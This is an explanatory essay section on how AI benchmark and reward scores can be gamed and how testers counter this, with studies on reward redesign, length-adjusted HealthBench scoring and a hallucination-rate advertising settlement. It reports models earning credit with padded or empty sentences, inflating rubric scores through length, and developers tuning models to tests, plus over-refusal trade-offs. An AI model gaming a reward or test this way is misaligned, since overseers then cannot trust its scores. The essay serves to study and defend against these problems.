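**Training on test-like items.** Models that did well on IFEval scored low on IFBench, an early sign of training on test-like items. Stanford HAI's 2026 report also cites research on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The research found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests built from Arena. Bean and colleagues add that a test can influence models even if nobody trains on its questions, because developers keep the methods that raise their scores on it.

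### When training on a score does improve behaviour

Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it added information that was not in the question, and the documents supported it. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers, so an empty sentence could no longer earn credit for being in a good answer.

They tested four models on five sets of questions, three of them not used in training. A judge not used in training found that the error rate in the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%. The answers also contained more supported sentences. When people checked one of the models, they found that the share of unsupported sentences had fallen from 33.2% to 24.8%. These reviewers preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, a lead too small to rule out chance.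 The trained model also refused less often when the documents couldn't answer the question, although a refusal would have been better.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved rubric training in a similar way. A rubric mostly rewards recall, because an answer meets each criterion by including something specific. They added precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined the two in a weighted F1 score. On HealthBench, which was not in the training data, answers from a model trained only on recall beat the original model's answers 22.1% of the time. With precision included, this rose to 74.1%. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons without a rubric, so doctors still need to confirm the results.

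### Countermeasures and their limits

Pairing measures, as Ryu and colleagues' reward does, makes it harder to raise one score at the expense of another. Refusal and over-refusal form a natural pair, since a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one tended to do worse on the other. Pairing works only for failures the tester has thought to measure. Pham and colleagues' copying penalty reduced copying, but nothing in the reward discouraged empty sentences.

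Length-adjusted scoring targets one common shortcut. A long reply has more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric, so the tester subtracts points for length. In a simple version, for a reply of $L$ characters,

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - b \cdot \max(0,\, L - L_0)$$

where $L_0$ is an allowance and $b$ is the penalty per extra character. If the penalty is 4 points per 1,000 characters, adding 2,000 characters beyond the allowance pays only if they earn more than 8 points.

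Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *KMed-31B Technical Report* how much the adjustment can matter on HealthBench. They trained a medical model in two ways, once with a reward that added up the judge's separate grades for each criterion, and once with a single score that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric.

| Reward | HealthBench Hard, raw | HealthBench Hard, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, raw | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
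|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Single score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The model trained on separate criteria wrote answers about twice as long. It scored higher on both raw measures but lower on both once they were adjusted for length. Artificial Analysis now reports only length-adjusted scores for both HealthBench and its professional version. But the size of the penalty is a value judgement, like any other weight, and it deducts as many points for a necessary warning as for padding of the same length.

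Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. Haas and colleagues could clean up SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it. Developers can still tune their models to a private test if they see their scores on it often enough.

Testers can replace saturated questions with harder ones, but then the scores no longer describe ordinary use. OpenAI built its newer safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Harder questions also saturate quickly. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to stay difficult.

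Checks on real use avoid this problem if the sample is representative. OpenAI estimates how often its models produce disallowed content on anonymised traffic that resembles real use. Its hallucination test instead uses conversations that users had flagged, as thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5*. Such a sample is useful for finding errors but overstates how common they are. For health questions, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that a panel of physicians compared the models' replies with those of other physicians, covering 3,500 responses. Checks like these give evidence closer to what users need, but outsiders usually can't repeat them because only the developer has the conversations.

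### A useful guide or false assurance?

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its Intelligence Index has limitations, but is confident that no other metric is more useful for comparing language models overall. There is a good case for using imperfect scores, since a buyer's alternatives may be advertising or a few trial conversations. Results on different tests also overlap a lot. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' missing scores from their known ones and got 92.1% of pairwise rankings right, allowing for a five-point margin. But predicting some scores from others doesn't show that the scores predict behaviour in use.

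*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that scores have some meaning but are not sufficient by themselves, and that people who rely on them should have them audited. Amatya and colleagues are stricter about factuality and say that no one should certify a system as reliable on automatic scores alone.

The danger is greatest when a company promises customers a particular score. Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Texas alleged the figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney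 General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the September 2024 settlement included no fine but set disclosure requirements.

By the rule for runs without a breach, even a tester with a perfect grader would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations to establish a rate that low. The hospitals would also have needed to know what counted as "severe", who had graded the summaries, and whether the patient records used in the test resembled their own.
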